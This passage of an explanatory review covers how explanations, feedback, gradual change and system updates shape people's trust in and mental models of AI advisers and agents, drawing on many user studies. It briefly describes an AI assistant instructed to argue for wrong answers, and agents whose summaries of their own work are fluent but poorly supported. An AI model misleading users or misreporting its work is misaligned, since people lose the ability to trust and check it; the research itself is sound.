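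Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first. They decided before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, and how often they followed its wrong advice.

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
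|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% | 48% |

Giving people the means to check an answer did not ensure that they checked it. The thinking-first designs helped, but people using them still did worse than people who had no AI to mislead them.

The designs also barely changed accuracy across all the photographs, which was 57 per cent with the thinking-first designs and 56 per cent with immediate advice. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with the thinking-first designs and 72 per cent with immediate advice. On that rough estimate, the thinking-first designs made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, with discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.19, but also more reluctant to follow any advice.

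The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. It does show that choosing a design by its ratings is risky. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its mistakes, and they gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best protected them from doing so.

### Making answers cheaper to check

People may not check a system's advice because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was right 80 per cent of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a route to it as an explanation. If the suggestion was wrong, the route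 went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

The explanation helped more when it saved people more work. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people accepted fewer wrong exits with the highlighted route and were more accurate overall. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation.

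Making the mistakes more obvious helped further. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people used this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The benefit almost certainly came from checking rather than from a better mental model of the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over short, medium and long routes so that people would not notice a pattern, and they gave no feedback during the main test. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI tended to fail, but they could still check each route.

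These results help explain why the highlighted words in Bansal's experiment helped so little. A person can check a route through a large maze much faster than they can find one. But to check whether a few highlighted words fairly represent a beer review, they have to read the review, which is the whole task. The words show what influenced the AI, but not whether its answer is right. A wrong route through a maze visibly crosses a wall, but few explanations outside a laboratory expose every mistake so reliably.

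### When the answer is right but the explanation is wrong

A language model can give a correct answer with false reasons. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied how such explanations affect people's understanding. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six photographs alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then another six alone. Finally, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

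Of four groups of 40 people, one had no help, one saw only the AI's answers, and the other two saw the answers with either correct or incorrect explanations. The answers were always right. The incorrect explanations referred to things visible in the photograph but gave features of a different style as the reason.

| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
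|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers. Both groups had seen equally good answers, so the incorrect explanations seem to have damaged the first group's mental model of the styles. The evidence is not strong, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The group with incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower than people who had correct explanations or no help.

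When people worked alone afterwards, those who had seen incorrect explanations were not significantly less accurate than any other group. Their accuracy was lower than that of the correct-explanation group, and the preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), treated this as support for the researchers' hypothesis. The published version says that the data do not support the hypothesis, although its abstract still describes an impairment.

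These people misunderstood architecture rather than the AI, but users often need to understand the task to catch a system's mistakes. Someone who has learned the wrong features of Art Deco may later accept a wrong answer because it matches those features. The experiment could not test this because the AI was never wrong. It also offers little evidence that good explanations teach, since people who saw correct explanations described the styles no better than people who saw only the answers.

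Language models also make it harder to correct users' mental models with explanations. Spitzer and colleagues point out that a language model's account of its own decision can differ from the process that produced it. A user could therefore learn about Art Deco from an accurate explanation of a building's style, but get a mistaken idea of how the AI recognises that style, and so of when the AI will fail.

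### What users infer from a language model's wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a language model's accuracy from its explanations. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

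People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, they had more confidence in the right one 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

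In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and wording. The longest typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest, which was not a meaningful difference. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers to the multiple-choice questions, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right only 33 per cent of the time.

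Wording had a more useful effect. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the ratings for explanations whose wording happened to match the model's own probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, however. Learning that an answer is doubtful does not tell a person which of the other three is right, though outside an experiment they could look it up or ask someone.

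Matching the wording to the model's confidence can help only to the extent that the confidence is accurate, and newer models still tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88 per cent confidence on average but were right 79 per cent of the time, and they were more overconfident on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on one difficult benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1 percentage points and the others by up to 59.6.

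Even a model with well-calibrated confidence may have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated such a model, which was only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52 per cent of its right answers.

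People who know the subject can make better use of explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on language models. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and then made a final choice. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' main error was relying too little on the agents. They did not adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent.

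When players and an agent disagreed, the agent's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. Players seem to have been checking the explanations, since an expert can compare a clue with what they already know.

The explanations also appeared to persuade players, who tended to trust those that contained quotations or resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the agent was right. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so better agents may have cited more clues. Their results suggest that the over-reliance seen in novices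 may not carry over to experts who answer first.

### An experiment to tell the mechanisms apart

Most of these experiments measured decisions while the explanation was on the screen. At that point, an explanation that teaches people about the task can have the same effect on their decisions as one that helps them check the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues tested people afterwards, but without the explanations or the AI's answers, so they could measure what people had learned about buildings but not whether people could tell when the AI was wrong.

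A better experiment for the form-reading program would randomly assign clerks to three groups. The first would see only the program's readings, and the second would see the readings with real explanations. The third would see the readings with empty explanations of the same length and style, such as a statement that the program had compared the form with thousands of others. All the clerks would then read new forms with the program's help but without explanations.

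Suppose that clerks who see only the readings accept 80 per cent of right ones and 70 per cent of wrong ones throughout. The table shows invented results for the other two groups that would be evidence for each mechanism. Each cell gives the share of right readings accepted, then the share of wrong ones.

| Mechanism | With real explanations | With empty explanations | The real-explanation group on new forms, without explanations |
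|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 80% / 70% |
| Checking | 90% / 40% | 80% / 70% | 80% / 70% |
| Teaching | 90% / 40% | 80% / 70% | 90% / 40% |

Real results would be less clear. Persuasion might last, and clerks would then accept more readings on the new forms, both right and wrong. Checking might also teach clerks, if one who corrects several amounts notices that they were all on faded forms. To see whether clerks have learned such a pattern, researchers could ask them to predict which new forms the program will misread before showing them its readings. Researchers could also make the explanations harder to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with written directions. This should reduce the benefit of checking but not what clerks have already learned.

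The clerks should learn the correct amounts during the first part of the experiment but not the second. Without feedback in the first part, they may not know which explanations accompanied mistakes, and so couldn't find a pattern in the mistakes.

The result would help designers decide whether and where to show explanations. If clerks learn from the explanations, they could study them in training or in a review at the end of the day instead of reading one for every form. If the explanations help clerks check, they need to be on the screen when the clerk decides, and verifying them needs to take less time than doing the original task. If the explanations only persuade clerks, designers should remove them, even if clerks like them.

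## Keeping the mental model accurate as experience grows and the system changes

A user's mental model can be correct at first and later become wrong. A clerk who learns that a form-reading program misreads faded ink may forget this after months of clear forms. Another clerk may still expect the fault long after an update has fixed it and introduced a new one. Anyone responsible for a system therefore needs to know what its users will learn from experience, what they will forget, and how an update affects what they already know.

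### What people learn from results

Experience corrects trust best when failures are frequent and users can see them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested how much it matters that users can see failures. People answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often people adopted its answer to the fifth question.

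When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the perfect record 67 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The people who judged skin-lesion predictions also got no feedback, and Ventura and colleagues found no effect of experience on their trust after controlling for the introduction they had read.

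Even with feedback, people learned only part of what they needed. In the first experiment, each student's last question was one they felt unsure about, and 61 per cent of those whose assistant had been wrong four times out of four still accepted its fifth answer. They had noticed the errors, because they rated the assistant as often wrong. But they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Which explanation a user believes matters because one who blames the errors on a poor grasp of physics may still trust the assistant about history, while one who suspects deception probably won't.

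Drivers learn little about rare failures from experience, even when the failures are obvious. If a car's lane-keeping fails dangerously once in 1,000 journeys on average, about 61 per cent of drivers who make 500 journeys a year will experience no failure in their first year. Their 500 successful journeys are good evidence that the system fails less often than once in 50 journeys, but very weak evidence about whether it fails once in 1,000 or once in a million.

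### When reliability changes gradually

Two online experiments published in 2024 examined how trust changes when a system slowly gets better or worse. Participants judged whether a grid of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, after an automated aid had given its recommendation. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and the grid appeared for only 1.2 seconds. In the first experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials for 53 people and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for 45, changing by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials. They rated their trust every ten trials, and nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

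Among people whose aid got worse, trust stayed high at first and then declined, so it followed the aid's capability after a delay. Trust also declined among people whose aid got better, and it was still low when the aid had become perfect. Yet these people's accuracy improved along with the aid's, so they were probably still following its advice on at least some trials.

In the second experiment, 49 new people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70 per cent to 100 per cent by the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that an aid which will improve with use should be about 70 per cent reliable before anyone works with it. The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people at random. In the first 50 trials,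 its members trusted their aid less than the other group trusted one that was right half the time. Although their trust rose, their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 per cent throughout, even in the last 150 trials, when they could have been right every time by following the aid.

The lack of feedback may explain much of this. Participants could judge the aid only by comparing its advice with their own impression. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time alone will agree with a perfect aid on 60 per cent of trials and with a 50 per cent reliable aid on 50 per cent. To that person, the perfect aid seems to be wrong on 40 per cent of trials, and the 50-point difference in reliability between the two aids appears as only a 10-point difference in agreement. In both experiments, the aid's reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own judgement, perhaps because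 they felt able to assess the aid.

### After a sudden failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied failures that nobody could miss. Forty participants watched YouTube videos while riding in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. In each of three 15-minute drives, they rated their trust eight times from 1 to 7, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

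The first drive was in sunshine. During the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly within its lane, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77. Participants took over about 3.3 times, up from 1.3, and the share of time they looked at the video fell from 42 to 27 per cent. These responses were sensible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the car's poorer steering from the effect of the higher stakes. Higher stakes are a good reason to watch the road more, but they don't make the car less capable.

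In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust immediately fell by 31 per cent of its previous level after an early failure and by 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve and kept rising until it recovered. Drivers' attention to the road fell back as quickly as it had risen, although Ebinger and colleagues had expected it, like trust, to return to normal slowly.

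They interpret this as a sign that trust closely follows a system's capability over time, but it may only have followed the last few minutes of driving. The drivers never learned why the car had swerved, so they could not tell whether the cause was gone. Two swerves in a 33-kilometre drive is about six per 100 kilometres, and ten minutes without a swerve is little evidence that the car is safe again. Full recovery of trust would have been justified if the drivers had known that the cause was temporary, such as confusing markings at roadworks. Ebinger and colleagues think trust took longer to recover than to fall because drivers had to revise their mental models, but they did not measure those models.

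### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) studied how experience shapes drivers' mental models by following people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, 37 owners took the same test six times. It had 20 true/false statements and three scenarios, and owners rated their confidence in each true/false answer.

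The participants' average score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 per cent, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. They already knew what the system does, scoring close to 90 per cent on those questions throughout. Their score on its limits rose from 57.5 to 65.9 per cent, also just short of significance. Their confidence showed a clear increase, from 70.6 to 84.1 per cent. The confidence figures are not directly comparable with the scores, because the lowest possible rating counted as 25 per cent, but confidence grew much more consistently than knowledge did.

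The averages conceal large differences between owners. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their final scores and confidence.

| Group at six months | Owners | Final score | Change in score (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
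| Low score, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

The largest group showed no measurable learning in six months but became much more confident. Sorting people by their final results exaggerates these contrasts, since someone who made unlucky guesses on the last test would be put in a low-scoring group and appear to have got worse. Still, about half the owners finished with low scores after six months of daily opportunities to learn. The study measured their confidence in their answers, not their trust in the car, so it can't show directly whether they came to overtrust it.

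At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator that presented situations cruise control could not handle. In *Longer-term exposure vs training*, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey compared them with two groups from an earlier study, one that had received almost no training and one that had received a thorough introduction. When a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle that the system did not detect, the trained drivers reacted sooner than the owners. The researchers conclude that six months of use gave drivers a poorer understanding than a short but extensive introduction. Test scores did not predict reaction times among the 27 owners. They did when the researchers pooled all three groups, but those groups also differed in training.

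The 15 drivers who forgot limits they had only read about would probably not have relearned them by driving more. In their road study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, they learned fastest on the first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, or about 115 miles. People soon learn whatever happens on an ordinary journey, and after that they learn little more from using the system.

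### How an update can make a correct model wrong

An update can change a system's limits while users' knowledge of them stays the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. They found that ordinary machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

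Suppose the form-reading program receives an update. The old version read 86 of 100 forms correctly and made 10 of its 14 mistakes on the 20 faded ones. The new version reads 19 of the 20 faded forms correctly, but it has started to misread sevens with a bar through them. Barred sevens appear on 20 of the clear forms, and the new version gets eight of those forms wrong. It makes no other mistakes on clear forms, so it reads 91 of the 100 forms correctly. The clerk has time to check 20 forms and corrects every mistake on them.

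| Version | Forms the clerk checks | Program alone | Mistakes caught | Correct after checking | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Faded | 86 | 10 of 14 | 96 | 0.71 |
| New | Faded | 91 | 1 of 9 | 92 | 0.11 |
| New | Barred sevens | 91 | 8 of 9 | 99 | 0.89 |

The program has improved by five forms, but the clerk and the program together have got worse by four. The clerk remembers the rule about faded forms and follows it as carefully as before. That rule was right last week, but following it now uses up nearly all the checking time on forms that no longer need it. If the clerk learns about the sevens, the same effort produces the best result of the three. A trust questionnaire would miss the problem, because slightly more trust in a slightly more accurate program looks like good calibration.

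Bansal and colleagues propose retraining an AI with a penalty for new errors on cases the old version got right. This may reduce accuracy. An update that read 14 of the 20 faded forms correctly and changed nothing else would get 90 forms right, compared with 91 for the more accurate update. But a clerk who kept checking faded forms would end with 96 correct instead of 92, without having to learn anything new. The more accurate update is better only if its makers can tell users where it now makes errors.

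### Systems that learn, and agents that act

The makers of the form-reading program could compare the two versions and describe the difference. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that this is much harder with systems that learn. One of the ironies is that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI becomes, the less people can understand it. Learning lets a system improve as it meets new situations, but each improvement can make its users' mental models out of date, and they may not know that anything has changed. Even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system responds to. Users then have to work out from experience how it behaves, and Endsley cites research in which people's accounts of a system were often very inaccurate and hard to correct.

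The National Academies committee expected training to become less able to keep people's mental models up to date, partly because these systems change and partly because training time is short. It also pointed out that people may use an AI in situations it was not trained for, where it is less capable even though nobody has altered it. For example, a program that reads handwritten forms will misread more of them if customers start using paler ink, and there will be no update to prompt a notice to its users.

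AI agents make projection, the third level of situation awareness, harder because an agent plans and carries out a series of actions, which its user has to anticipate instead of judging one answer. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, divide the difficulty into three parts. First, nobody can know an agent's full course of action in advance. An agent asked to clear a backlog of forms might look up a customer, send an email, alter a record and change its plan after each result. Second, its summary of what it did may be fluent but poorly supported by evidence. Third, it may handle the next batch differently because its developers have changed its model, instructions or tools, or because its own memory has changed what it pays attention to.

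Errors in projection accumulate over a long task. A user who can predict each step with 95 per cent accuracy has only about a 36 per cent chance of predicting all of a 20-step task, if the steps are independent. Being able to predict single steps is therefore a poor basis for leaving the agent unsupervised for an hour. Lou and colleagues also warn that repeated interaction, which normally aligns people's understanding, may cause a person's and an adapting agent's understanding to diverge, though their paper is conceptual and they do not test this.

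Users may also get no feedback to learn from, because an agent can take many steps without revealing a mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives an example from Lovable, whose AI agent builds apps. The agent wrote an access check that "allows the people it should block", and more than 170 apps shipped with it before anyone noticed. The people who ordered those apps had good reason to think the agent had succeeded.

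*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users of complex systems have more trouble forming a correct mental model than applying one. The researchers asked people to predict what an algorithm would do and compared their mental models with its true objective. People whose model matched completely made 97.5 per cent of their predictions correctly, but only 133 of 1,250 participants had a close or complete match. Nearly all of those 133 had worked with algorithms built on what the researchers call available, compact and aligned concepts, roughly a single familiar idea that the algorithm applies as a person would. With those algorithms, 61 per cent of people formed a good model, compared with less than 1 per cent with the others. An agent that replans as it goes is unlikely to fit one familiar idea.

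These algorithms were still much simpler than agents. The long-term evidence on mental models comes from cruise control, the evidence on gradual change comes from an aid that chose between two colours, and the evidence on updates comes from programs that sort cases into categories. Researchers are still working out how to study people's mental models of agents, the subject of a 2026 workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. The same problems are probably worse with agents, but nobody has yet followed users of agents for long enough to measure this.

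### A maintenance routine

Before releasing an update, its makers should run both versions on the same cases and list those that only the new one gets wrong. They should then tell users which limits have gone and which are new. An announcement that "accuracy has risen from 86 to 91 per cent" would encourage clerks to trust the program more but leave them checking the wrong forms. "You no longer need to check faded forms, but check any with a barred seven" is about as quick to read and identifies the forms that need checking. Endsley recommends testing changed AI systems with their users before each deployment and giving users refresher training on what has changed.

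Users also need to rehearse rare failures, because ordinary use will not remind them of these. They can do this in a simulator. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, a study of 16 drivers new to cruise control, points out that drivers can safely make mistakes in a simulator and learn from them, while staging the same situations on real roads may be impractical or dangerous. No study has established how often people need such practice, so the time between sessions should depend on how quickly their test results decline.

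Those tests should use the same kind of paired cases as the original assessment, with some added for limits that an update has removed. Recording confidence will identify people like the 12 car owners who were sure of themselves and often wrong. Users can misjudge whether they are up to date, as they can with other self-ratings. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, although 45 per cent reported more complacency and 21 per cent relied on it too much. People who work with several agents need a separate test for each. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) did this by having people play a game with several AI advisers, then say in which situations each had given wrong suggestions.

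*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks users how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks and what they would change about how they work with agents. After a failure, the second answer is more useful for calibration. Someone who plans to delegate as often as before but check every change to a customer's record has learned something specific, while someone who plans to delegate less of everything may only have lost trust.

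Discrimination should be measured repeatedly, since a single measurement can mislead. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that records a person's trust step by step alongside an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. One participant, who was not a legal expert, began a legal task with trust of 0.66 when the estimate for the AI was 0.93. The AI then got worse and its estimate fell to 0.73, but the participant's trust stayed the same. The gap had shrunk from 0.27 to 0.07, so a measurement taken only then would have suggested that the participant was well calibrated. Later the participant's trust rose to 0.88 although the AI had not improved. Across 144 recorded steps, people's trust hardly responded when the AI got worse.

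For the form-reading program, a supervisor could mix forms with known answers into each month's work and record how often the clerks as a group accept right readings and how often they accept wrong ones. In the worked example, the supervisor would detect the problem from the fall in discrimination in the first batch after the update.

Agents are harder to monitor this way because their work is seldom simply right or wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests measuring how consistent and predictable an agent is on each kind of task. People could then fully delegate the tasks it does dependably and add human checks at the critical points of the others. The paper also proposes testing whether these measurements calibrate users' trust better than the agent's stated confidence does, and following users over time to see whether their trust converges on the agent's true reliability.
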